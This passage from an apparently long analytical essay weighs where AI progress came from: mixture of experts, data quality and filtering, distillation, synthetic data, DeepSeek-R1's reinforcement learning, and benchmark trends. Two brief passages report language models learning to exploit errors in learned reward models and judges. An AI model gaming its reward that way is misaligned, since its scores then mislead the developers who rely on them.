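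If the true gain from mixture of experts at the frontier of 2023 was 7 instead of 2, with the other factors unchanged, the total gain rises to almost 12,000. Mixture of experts then gets about 21% of the credit, and the share for the step from LSTM to transformer falls from 72% to 63%. With a gain of 20, the shares are 29% and 56%. The transformer is still the largest contributor, but later improvements to it look much more significant. The value of mixture of experts in large models also became clear only after years of work on training the experts and spreading them across many processors.

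### Frequent small multipliers or two large ones?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described progress inside AI companies very differently. In a 2025 passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he wrote that every leading company regularly finds "compute multipliers" that make training more efficient. He described multipliers of about 1.2 as frequent, about 2 as occasional and about 10 as rare. He guessed that together they now make training about four times as efficient each year.

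A tenfold multiplier is equivalent to slightly more than three twofold multipliers combined, or almost 13 multipliers of 1.2. If a company finds 13 small improvements for every very large one, the small ones contribute about as much. Amodei didn't say how many of each kind there have been, so his account doesn't settle whether small improvements or breakthroughs mattered more, but he gives small improvements a much bigger role than Gundlach and colleagues do.

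Steven Byrnes, who wrote the essay, doubts the total. He reads Amodei as implying a gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years of work on transformers, but he can find only about a tenfold gain in the core learning algorithm. His estimate combines a factor of 2 or 3 for mixture of experts, less than 1.5 for the small changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and perhaps 2 for everything they left out.

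Byrnes suspects that much of the difference is double counting. Suppose a company's processors run at 60% of their theoretical speed. The company buys more of them, and communication between them lowers the figure to 40%. Engineers then rewrite the software and bring it back to 60%. The company may record a 1.5-fold improvement in its methods, but an outside observer would see more processors running at the same efficiency as before, and the growth of compute already includes all of the gain.

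A reader in the comments collected figures that support this. In published accounts of large training runs from 2019 to 2025, utilization stayed between about 30% and 55% with no clear upward trend, despite constant work on the software. Byrnes also points out that such gains are limited because utilization can't exceed 100%.

He admits that his own estimate has weaknesses, since he has never trained a language model and Amodei has seen unpublished results. The reader who collected the utilization figures also listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. The reader credited one of them, the optimizer Muon, with a twofold gain by itself. A member of Gundlach's team replied that they had limited the study to the period Ho and colleagues covered, which ended in 2023. Some readers also objected that Amodei's fourfold rate was a guess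 about 2025, not an average over seven years.

The two accounts also measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues start from the LSTM, so the transformer accounts for most of their total. Amodei was describing improvements to transformers, which can be a small share of the progress since the LSTM even if they are nearly all of what a company's researchers work on in a given year. His multipliers may also include better data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test. They did not test post-training either, and Ho notes that models improved considerably in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, so improvements whose value comes from growing compute can't explain that gain.

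## How much of the gain came from better training data

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same text, so their experiments couldn't measure the effect of better text. Ho and colleagues' formula doesn't separate that effect from those of other improvements. Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that this hides the main cause, because much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data.

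Millidge, an AI researcher, compares two families of open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's newer Qwen3. They have almost the same architecture and training set-up, but Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes this almost entirely to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks that benchmarks test. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, so it can probably answer more questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't test this. Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of *synthetic data* (text written by other models), including mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

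The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data, because training on a larger data set also takes more compute. Millidge called his evidence "theoretically just vibes" and proposed a proper test in which models would be trained with an old and a new recipe, each on both old and new data, using the same compute each time. He expected most of the gain to come from the data.

His claim is about benchmarks, but Ho and colleagues measured their 22,000-fold gain by loss, so we can't infer from it how much of that gain came from data. Training a model on mathematics practice questions helps it with mathematics tests but does little to improve its predictions of the text of Wikipedia articles.

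### Seven recipes and seven data sets

In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published a larger version of the test. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they chose one public training recipe and one public data set. The recipes run from OpenAI's GPT-2 to Ai2's OLMo-2. The oldest data set, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on crawls of the whole web and keeps the pages that a trained classifier rates as likely to improve a model.

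Patel and Han trained models with five compute budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and looked for the best model size at each. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They couldn't use loss, because a model has an advantage on text that resembles its own training data. The table gives their results at 10^19 FLOP. The combined gain in the last row comes from compounding their yearly rate over six years.

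| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute-equivalent gain | Gain per year | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0 | 1.51 | about 65% |
| Better recipes | 3.7 | 1.24 | about 35% |
| Both together | about 15 | 1.57 | |

The shares assume that the two gains multiply, which would give a 44-fold combined gain, but the measured combined gain is only about a third of that. If we credit data with its full factor of 12, recipes add a factor of 1.25 and data's share is 92%. If we credit recipes with their full factor of 3.7, data adds a factor of about 4 and its share is 52%. Data therefore accounts for at least half of the gain in this experiment, but its exact share depends on how we divide the overlap.

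Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two gains as mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and data set at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and adding one effect for the recipe and one for the data set explained 88% of the variation in scores. But even when effects on benchmark scores add, the corresponding compute gains need not multiply, because an extra point can take much more compute at one level of performance than at another. Gundlach and colleagues found a mismatch of similar size when they multiplied the separate gains from transformer refinements.

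"Better" data here means better for these ten benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, one of the older data sets, scored much worse than those trained on OpenWebText, even though the Pile's designers had made it more varied. It includes medical papers, code, patents and legal opinions, which probably help little with general multiple-choice questions in English. The data sets could rank quite differently on a programming test.

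### What small runs leave out

All seven recipes are for transformers, so the test excludes the switch from LSTMs. Including it could reverse the result. If the transformer contributed another 9.6-fold gain, as Ho and colleagues estimated, architecture and recipes together would account for a gain of about 36-fold, and data's share would fall to about 41%. This calculation is rough because it combines a gain measured by loss with gains measured on benchmarks.

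The runs were also tiny compared with those for frontier models, which use tens of millions of times more compute. Patel and Han acknowledge that some recipe changes only matter at large scale. For example, OLMo-2 normalizes queries and keys before comparing them, which helps keep large training runs stable but does little for a small run that was already stable. The results also don't count memory savings, such as those from grouped-query attention.

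Patel and Han suggest that recipe changes may have been most valuable for making large training runs possible. As models and computing clusters grow, gradients can explode or memory can run out. If the GPT-2 recipe fails at 10^25 FLOP, more compute won't help, so the compute-equivalent gain of a recipe that works at that scale has no finite value.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes Canon layers, a recipe change that lets each token draw directly on its nearest neighbours. An earlier academic comparison with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens had found no clear benefit, even though each run used almost 80 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest. With at least ten times as many tokens and better text, transformers with Canon layers beat ordinary ones in every matched comparison. The new experiments changed both the amount and the quality of the text, so it is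 unclear which mattered. If it was the quality, the value of this recipe change depends on the data.

### Filtering matters less as compute grows

Data improvements may also look more valuable in small runs than they are at larger scale. Patel and Han suspect that small models benefit most from clean text because they have little capacity to waste. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested this on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They made five filtered versions of the sample, the strictest of which kept about 2% of the text. They then trained models of different sizes, repeating the text many times if necessary.

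A model with 15 million parameters seemed unlikely ever to do as well with the unfiltered text as with most of the filtered versions. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better with the unfiltered text than with any of the five filtered versions. A strict filter leaves so little text that a long training run has to repeat it many times, and the model learns less from each repetition. Larger models also seem able to learn from poor text without getting worse at predicting good text. Even pages with their words in random order eventually helped, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

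Filtering therefore helps less as compute grows, unlike the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which increases. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) had already found a similar pattern for models that learn from images and captions. Keeping only the best 10–20% of the data worked best with little compute, but the benefit fell quickly as training runs got longer.

Filtering seems likely to keep helping well beyond the scale of today's largest training runs. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would become better than training on a standard filtered version at about 10^30 FLOP, around 2,000 times the compute they give for the largest current runs. This is a long extrapolation, because their largest sample had 10 billion tokens. Filtering probably helps the largest current models less than it helped those in Patel and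 Han's experiment, so their factor of 12 may overstate the gain from better text selection at that scale.

### GPT-2 for $73

Nanochat, an open project by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy to train small language models as cheaply as possible, provides a check on the total gain. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026), Karpathy reports matching GPT-2's score on a collection of 22 tests after three hours of training on eight GPUs, at a cost of about $73. He estimates that OpenAI's original week-long training run in 2019 cost about $43,000. The cost of reaching this score therefore fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

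Karpathy credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data, but doesn't say how much each contributed. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses at a split:

| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 8 | 33% |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Optimizations for the particular set-up | 2.5 | 14% |

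Excluding hardware, better data accounts for 45% of the gain in Byrnes's breakdown. Patel and Han's experiment gave a larger share, but the two figures don't really conflict. Only Byrnes's 600-fold total comes from actual training runs, and he chose the individual factors to show that this total was compatible with his other views.

The project's own records give firmer evidence about the effect of one change in training data. Nanochat's *Leaderboard* shows that the time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 3.04 to 1.80 hours in four steps between late January and early March 2026. The largest step, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, came mainly from switching to ClimbMix, a data set from the chip company NVIDIA. This step accounts for about 60% of the speed-up on a log scale.

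Karpathy had tried several other well-known data sets before ClimbMix, and each had made the results worse or no better. Finding better data took trial and error, much as improving an architecture does. Small gains are also hard to detect. When he ran the same training command seven times with ClimbMix, three of the models fell short of GPT-2's score, although the average was slightly above it.

### Using up the web

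Choosing and cleaning text is incremental work, and the supply of text is limited. Most of the data sets in Patel and Han's experiment are different selections from Common Crawl. Once developers have found the most useful pages, a better filter can bring only limited gains. Strict selection also leaves too little text for the largest models. Mohri and colleagues point out that DCLM-Baseline, a well-known filtered data set, has about 3.8 trillion tokens. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 20 trillion, by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

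Developers can also pay people to write new material. Millidge estimated in 2025 that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, each had revenues of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI companies. Experts write questions, answers and examples of reasoning for particular skills, and developers build practice tasks for reinforcement learning. This can continue as long as companies are willing to pay for it. Millidge compared this approach to the *expert systems* of earlier decades, for which programmers wrote down specialists' knowledge as rules. He took the need for so much hand-made material as a sign that the models still lacked an essential ability to learn.

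### Distillation

The largest single gains related to data come from *distillation*, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". The student gets more information about each position than in ordinary training, because the teacher can supply a probability for every possible next token, whereas the training text shows only which token came next. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT language model but took only 3% of the compute to train.

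But this figure leaves out the compute that went into the teacher. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. They found that distillation saves compute only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and only up to a limit that depends on the student's size. Given enough data or compute, ordinary training reaches at least as low a loss. A stronger teacher can also produce a worse student if the gap between them is too large.

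Distillation therefore makes existing abilities much cheaper, but someone usually has to train a more capable model first. Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason the cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen about threefold a year. A record of the cheapest models that reach a fixed score could show large jumps from distillation even if the best models were improving slowly.

### Can models make their own training text?

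Synthetic data could help the best models more, because it can extend a limited supply of human writing. A common method is to have a model rewrite web pages in another form, such as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested this with more than 1,000 models. With large amounts of training data, a mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rewritten text alone was no faster than web text, and textbook-style synthetic text alone was clearly worse.

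A gain of 5 to 10 would put rewriting close to Ho and colleagues' estimate for the transformer. But it doesn't include the cost of writing the text. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, add this cost to the usual rule for training compute:

C = 6ND + 4MRD

N and D are again the model's parameters and training tokens, M is the number of parameters in the rewriter, and R is the share of text that is rewritten. The factor of 4 covers reading the original and writing the new version. If the two models are the same size and all the text is rewritten, the total compute is 10ND, or 67% more than training alone. If the new model is ten times as large as the rewriter, rewriting adds only about 7%.

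Rewriting therefore takes less compute relative to training as models grow. Roberts and colleagues estimate that the best share of rewritten text for training a model to predict general web text rises from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22. A model trained with the 32% share at 10^22 FLOP predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better than the model that had done the rewriting, using only about a tenth of that model's training compute.

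That rewriter had learned from high-quality mathematics and code, so it may have passed on knowledge that was missing from the web pages. A second experiment mostly ruled this out. Roberts and colleagues trained a rewriter of the same size as the final model on only 5 billion tokens of web text, then briefly on examples from a stronger model. Adding its rewrites of the web text still worked better than repeating the original, at every size they tried up to 3 billion parameters. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that another method made a small collection of text worth up to 5.2 times as many tokens as repetition did.

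These results make it less likely that a shortage of human text will soon stop progress. They don't yet show that synthetic data can produce a large jump at the frontier, where training runs use tens of thousands of times more compute than the largest run by Roberts and colleagues. Rewriting still helped when they started from the more carefully selected DCLM text, but by less, so part of its benefit may overlap with that of better filtering.

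## Did the AlphaGo recipe carry over to language models?

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first *reasoning model*, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Developers train such models on problems whose answers a computer can check, so a transformer learns from the results of its own attempts, much as AlphaGo did. Reasoning models are therefore a test of whether combining existing methods can produce a large gain. They also go through a stage of training that experiments on pretraining leave out.

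OpenAI published little about o1's training. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar method. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) presented two models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1.

### Training on checked answers

DeepSeek-R1-Zero began as an ordinary language model that had learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek then used *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, which repeats four steps:

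1. *Sample.* The model writes 16 solutions to the same question. It picks tokens at random according to its own probabilities, so the solutions differ.
2. *Check.* A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. Correct solutions earn a reward. (DeepSeek also gave a reward for laying out the answer in the required format.)
3. *Compare.* The program works out how much better or worse each solution did than the group's average.
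4. *Update.* Training makes the tokens of the better solutions more likely and those of the worse ones less likely.

The third step uses the formula

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the solution's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. The result, A, is the solution's *advantage*.

Suppose the model writes four solutions and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct solution gets an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three of the four were correct, each correct one would get 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. Rare successes and rare failures therefore have the largest effect. If all four solutions are right, or all four are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model has nothing to learn from them.

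DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 solutions per question. The total, about 5.3 million solutions, is close to the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The solutions also grew much longer, although nobody had trained the model to write more.

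Even this gain was not entirely smooth, since accuracy and solution length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum solution length to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 training steps.

For DeepSeek-R1, the company added example solutions in a readable style, a round of ordinary training on selected answers, and a second round of reinforcement learning. These stages raised the AIME score only from 77.9% to 79.8%, so nearly all of the gain in mathematics had come from a single earlier stage of training. They helped more in programming, where the model's contest rating rose from 1,444 to 2,029, and they made the model much better at following instructions.

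### What returned from AlphaGo

| | AlphaGo Zero | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random network | Pretrained language model |
| Source of problems | Games against itself | Questions with known answers or tests |
| Feedback | Result of the game | Result of an automatic check |
| What the network learns to produce | The tree search's choices | Its own better-than-average solutions |
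| Value network | Yes | No |
| Extra computation when answering | More simulations | Longer written working |

Learning from outcomes returned with language models, where it has had great success. The methods are closer to REINFORCE, which DeepMind used in the first AlphaGo and later dropped, than to AlphaGo Zero's training, in which the network learned to imitate its own search.

Reasoning models also use extra computation before they answer, as AlphaGo did before each move. On a set of 2024 mathematics competition problems, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of working and solved 61.8%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model, wrote an average of 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. Giving GPT-4o 64 attempts at each problem and taking the most common answer raised its score on the AIME, a US mathematics competition, only from 9.3% to 13.4%. A reasoning model can find and correct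 errors earlier in its working, which separate attempts can't do for one another.

The transformer's design also helps explain why writing out more reasoning should help. Rohan Anil, who helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini models, gave the explanation in an interview covered by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026). A transformer has a fixed number of layers, usually no more than about a hundred, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence before producing a token. Each token it writes allows another pass through the layers, so a model with 60 layers that writes 8,793 tokens can do more than 500,000 layer steps in sequence. Chain-of-thought reasoning thus restores some of the sequential computation that was given up to make parallel training possible. Anil regards it as a patch for a weakness in the architecture, because the model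 has to write everything out one token at a time.

The value network mostly disappeared. Earlier reinforcement learning for language models often used a second network, usually about as large as the language model, to predict the reward from a partly written answer. This was hard because only finished answers receive a reward. DeepSeek's method replaces the prediction with the average reward for a group of answers to the same question.

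Self-play did not carry over either. When a Go program plays itself, its opponent improves along with it, so it never runs out of suitable problems. A language model needs people or other programs to provide questions that are neither too easy nor too hard.

### Why the search tree did not help DeepSeek

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek tried to use the full AlphaGo Zero loop. They had the model divide its solutions into marked steps, and used tree search with a value network to find correct answers. They then trained the model and the value network on the results and repeated the process.

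DeepSeek reported two obstacles to improving a language model through tree search. The first was the number of possible continuations. A Go position has at most 361 legal moves, whereas a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary that may exceed 100,000. DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could add at each point, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The second was training a value network, which guides each step of the search by judging partial solutions. DeepSeek could not train one accurate enough for the model to keep improving through repeated rounds of search and training. Tree search did help at answer time when it used a value network that was already trained.

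*Process reward models*, which score each step of a solution, ran into related problems. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning or to tell whether an intermediate step is right. A learned reward model can also score steps wrongly, and the language model learned to exploit these mistakes.

Guo and colleagues caution that their failures don't prove these methods can't work. *DeepSearch* (2025) put tree search back into training for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It reports an average accuracy of 63% on mathematics tests, a record for that size, with 5.7 times fewer GPU hours. This is one result for a very small model, but it suggests the obstacles are practical.

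The full recipe did carry over in Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combines a language model with AlphaZero's kind of search and reinforcement learning. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. In July 2024 it solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored at silver-medal level. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took days.

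Lean removes much of the difficulty that DeepSeek described. It accepts or rejects each step and lists what remains to be proved, so a proof has definite positions and legal moves, as a board game does. But olympiad mathematics does not require a search tree. A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores with language models that wrote proofs in ordinary language.

### Was o1 a new idea?

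The main parts of this training existed at least two years before o1. In 2022 researchers showed that language models solve more problems when the prompt includes examples with written-out reasoning, a technique called *chain-of-thought prompting*. Others found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt was often enough. Work on process rewards began the same year.

The closest precursor is STaR, also from 2022. It had a model write reasoning for many questions, trained the model on the attempts that led to correct answers, and repeated the cycle. STaR learned only from successes, while DeepSeek's method also makes failed attempts less likely.

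Reasoning models arrived in late 2024, though the parts were available in 2022. One explanation for the delay is that base models had to become good enough first, because the training can't start unless some attempts succeed. The table shows how often at least one solution in a group of 16 is correct.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Groups of 16 with a success |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% |
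| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 81% |

A gradual improvement in the base model can therefore make the same training method go from useless to effective. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on written reasoning was probably the greatest single leap in AI performance in recent years. It also thinks the method works very poorly below a certain scale, but notes that nobody has measured its compute-equivalent gain at different scales.

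DeepSeek's experience mostly fits this explanation. Its early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME problems, but models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially.

Size alone doesn't determine the threshold, though. DeepSeek later applied the method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics. After about 10,000 updates it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9% for the standard version. Qwen2-Math-7B is also useful evidence because it came out in August 2024, before o1, so it can't have learned anything from o1. DeepSeek's own base model, by contrast, was trained on text that included web pages with answers from OpenAI's models, which may have made reasoning easier to learn.

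Smaller models seem to have more trouble discovering long reasoning than using it. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on the AIME when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning, but 72.6% when DeepSeek trained it on solutions from DeepSeek-R1. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions scored 28.9%, about three times GPT-4o's score.

o1's training method is an incremental improvement in design. It keeps the transformer and pretraining, and adds a stage built from known parts. It resembles the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui more than AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI deserves credit for showing that these parts work together at scale, which was not obvious beforehand. But DeepSeek published a comparable model four months later, which suggests that other companies could have done the same.

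### Worth ten times the compute

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated the gain in August 2025. They fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model. On a set of difficult science questions, o1 did as well as GPT-4o would have done with about nine times as much pretraining compute. Across three tests and several pairs of models, most estimates of this multiple fell between 1 and 100, with a central value of about 10.

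The reasoning gain is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate of 9.6 for the transformer, but their figure is for predicting text, while the reasoning gain is for answering test questions and includes the benefit of thinking longer. Ho and Berg tried to separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. Each contributed roughly a factor of three. Extended thinking also made the answers 10 to 20 times as long, and a comparison of training compute doesn't include the extra compute needed to generate them.

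The estimate also relies on guesses about which earlier model each reasoning model came from. Ho and Berg assumed that o1 came from GPT-4o and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from an earlier Claude model. If the newer models had better pretraining, some of the gain came from that rather than from reasoning. There were also too few models to fit the curves well.

Reasoning helps more on some tasks than on others. About 10% of the tests in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no improvement from it, including one that involves guessing where a photograph was taken. The largest gains were in subjects such as mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

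### A small jump and a faster trend

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* (2026) tested whether AI as a whole left its earlier trend, which a compute-equivalent gain doesn't show. For each of four measures of ability, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and checked how well they predicted later ones. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and two straight lines described the results best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

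One of these measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many tests into a single scale. In Epoch AI's update with data from 1 September 2026, the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best earlier models.

When o1's first versions came out in September 2024, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the older line at about 132.6. That jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. This roughly agrees with Ho and Berg's tenfold gain, which, like the transformer's, would equal slightly less than a year of combined progress in compute and methods.

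The jump in performance with o1 was much smaller than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and smaller than the first AlphaGo's jump in Go, which equaled six years of progress. The faster improvement after o1 mattered more. By June 2026 the best reasoning model was about 18 points above where the earlier trend would have reached, and only about a quarter of that lead came from the initial jump.

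METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a different measure. It finds how long skilled people take to do various tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. It calls this the model's *time horizon*. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the number of days in which the best models' time horizon doubled:

| Models from | Old set of tasks | New set of tasks |
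|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 | 196 |
| 2023 onwards | 165 | 131 |
| 2024 onwards | 109 | 89 |

A doubling time of 196 days means that time horizons grow about 3.6-fold a year, and 89 days means about 17-fold. METR warns that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. It also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. In November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, although the time horizons of individual models could shift by more than a factor of two.

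It is less certain that reasoning caused the acceleration. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024 in its own index, five months before o1, and to October 2024 in METR's data. Over the same months, companies were using more reinforcement learning and more computation at answer time, so the records can't show how much each contributed. The measures are also biased towards programming and mathematics. The fourth measure in Epoch AI's study, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

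The faster rate could also have been temporary. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep increasing the compute for reinforcement learning at the pace of that time for only one or two years. The index showed no clear sign of a slowdown by June 2026.

Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up again. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Epoch AI's scores also show a speed-up. Anthropic's best models gained about 11 points a year between February and November 2025, and about 23 a year from then until June 2026. Reasoning models alone can't explain this second speed-up, because Anthropic already had them at the start of 2025.

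### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model anything new or only makes it more likely to use reasoning it could already produce. Guo and colleagues lean towards the second view, writing that pretrained models already have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning.

The usual test is to give the base model many attempts and count a problem as solved if any of them is correct. In April 2025 a group led by researchers at Tsinghua University compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models solved more when each had many, sometimes hundreds. The group concluded that training made the models more reliable but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

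With many attempts, a model can also get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. The group read some of the solutions to the hardest problems and found valid reasoning for most of those problems, so luck doesn't explain the whole result.

The next month, a team at NVIDIA reported contrary evidence after training a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some tasks that the base model failed however many attempts it had. The Tsinghua result may therefore apply mainly to short training on familiar kinds of problems.

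Another 2025 experiment showed how much the effect of reinforcement learning can depend on the base model. Researchers gave random rewards to a Qwen model specialized in mathematics, and its score on a standard test still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they must have strengthened habits the model already had. They did little for models from other families. Many academic experiments use Qwen models, so their results may exaggerate the extent to which reinforcement learning only draws out abilities a model already has.

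The distinction is also hard to draw for long solutions. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, it will complete the proof 36% of the time. The base model arguably had the ability already, but it succeeded too rarely for anyone to use it. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network could also have played any winning game by chance, yet few people would say that training only drew out its skill at Go.

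Future progress depends on how much the training helps with tasks unlike those it includes. Forethought knows of no publicly proposed way to measure this clearly, and experiments on short mathematics problems can't settle the question.

### Jerry Tworek's doubts

Jerry Tworek, who worked on o1 and its successor o3 at OpenAI, used to believe that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece of AGI. In 2024 he thought AGI might arrive the following year. He has since left OpenAI and changed his mind.

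His main objection is that a model can't learn from its failures once people are using it. When models fail, "you get kind of hopeless pretty quickly", he said in a podcast quoted in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*. In the later interview covered by 机器之心, he argued that scores keep rising because companies design training tasks for the abilities they want and then test models on similar tasks. Users bring vaguer problems in new combinations. When a model fails at one, it doesn't learn from the failure itself, so people at the laboratory have to collect examples and train it again.

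Tworek knows this kind of training firsthand, but he also has a stake in the argument because he and Anil founded Core Automation, which is developing an architecture meant to keep learning after release.

Some recent evidence supports him. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new set of tests that METR published in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but were weaker where the work required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

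Tworek's claim that the whole approach lacks something basic goes further than these results, which show a gap between kinds of task. Ho and Berg found some benefit from reasoning on about nine tenths of Epoch AI's tests, and they expected the benefit to spread to tasks that are harder to check. DeepSeek's experience shows why that may be slow. It had to use a learned judge for writing and other open-ended work, and it limited this part of the final training to 400 steps because longer training increased the risk that the model would exploit the judge's mistakes.

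## Does further progress need another breakthrough, and how soon could one come?

Many researchers share Tworek's view that today's methods lack something basic. Some of them expect AI to improve little until someone finds a new approach. Others expect it to keep improving but never to become AGI without a fundamentally different design. Results since 2024 are strong evidence against a stall, but much weaker evidence about whether current methods can lead to AGI.

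### Doubts about scaling

Ilya Sutskever helped design AlexNet, co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he called the years from about 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He expected another age of research from 2026. He thought training models at 100 times the scale would make a difference but would not transform what they can do. He was puzzled that models did so well on benchmarks but so badly in practical use, and suspected that they generalize poorly. He wouldn't say what he thought was missing, because his company is working on it.

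The division into ages is too neat, because between 2020 and 2025 developers also corrected the balance between model size and training text, found much better data, and added reinforcement learning on checked answers. These were incremental improvements in design, but some helped as much as a large increase in compute would have.

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI. Some of them may expect scaling combined with a series of incremental improvements to be enough, so the figure doesn't show how many thought a paradigm shift was necessary.

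Stanford University asks the AI100 panel to assess the field every five years. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the 12 experts on the November 2026 panel think scaling is running short of new high-quality data and that compute for the largest models costs too much. They expect the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. They did not predict a slowdown, though. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, reports that they also concluded the next five years should be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues.

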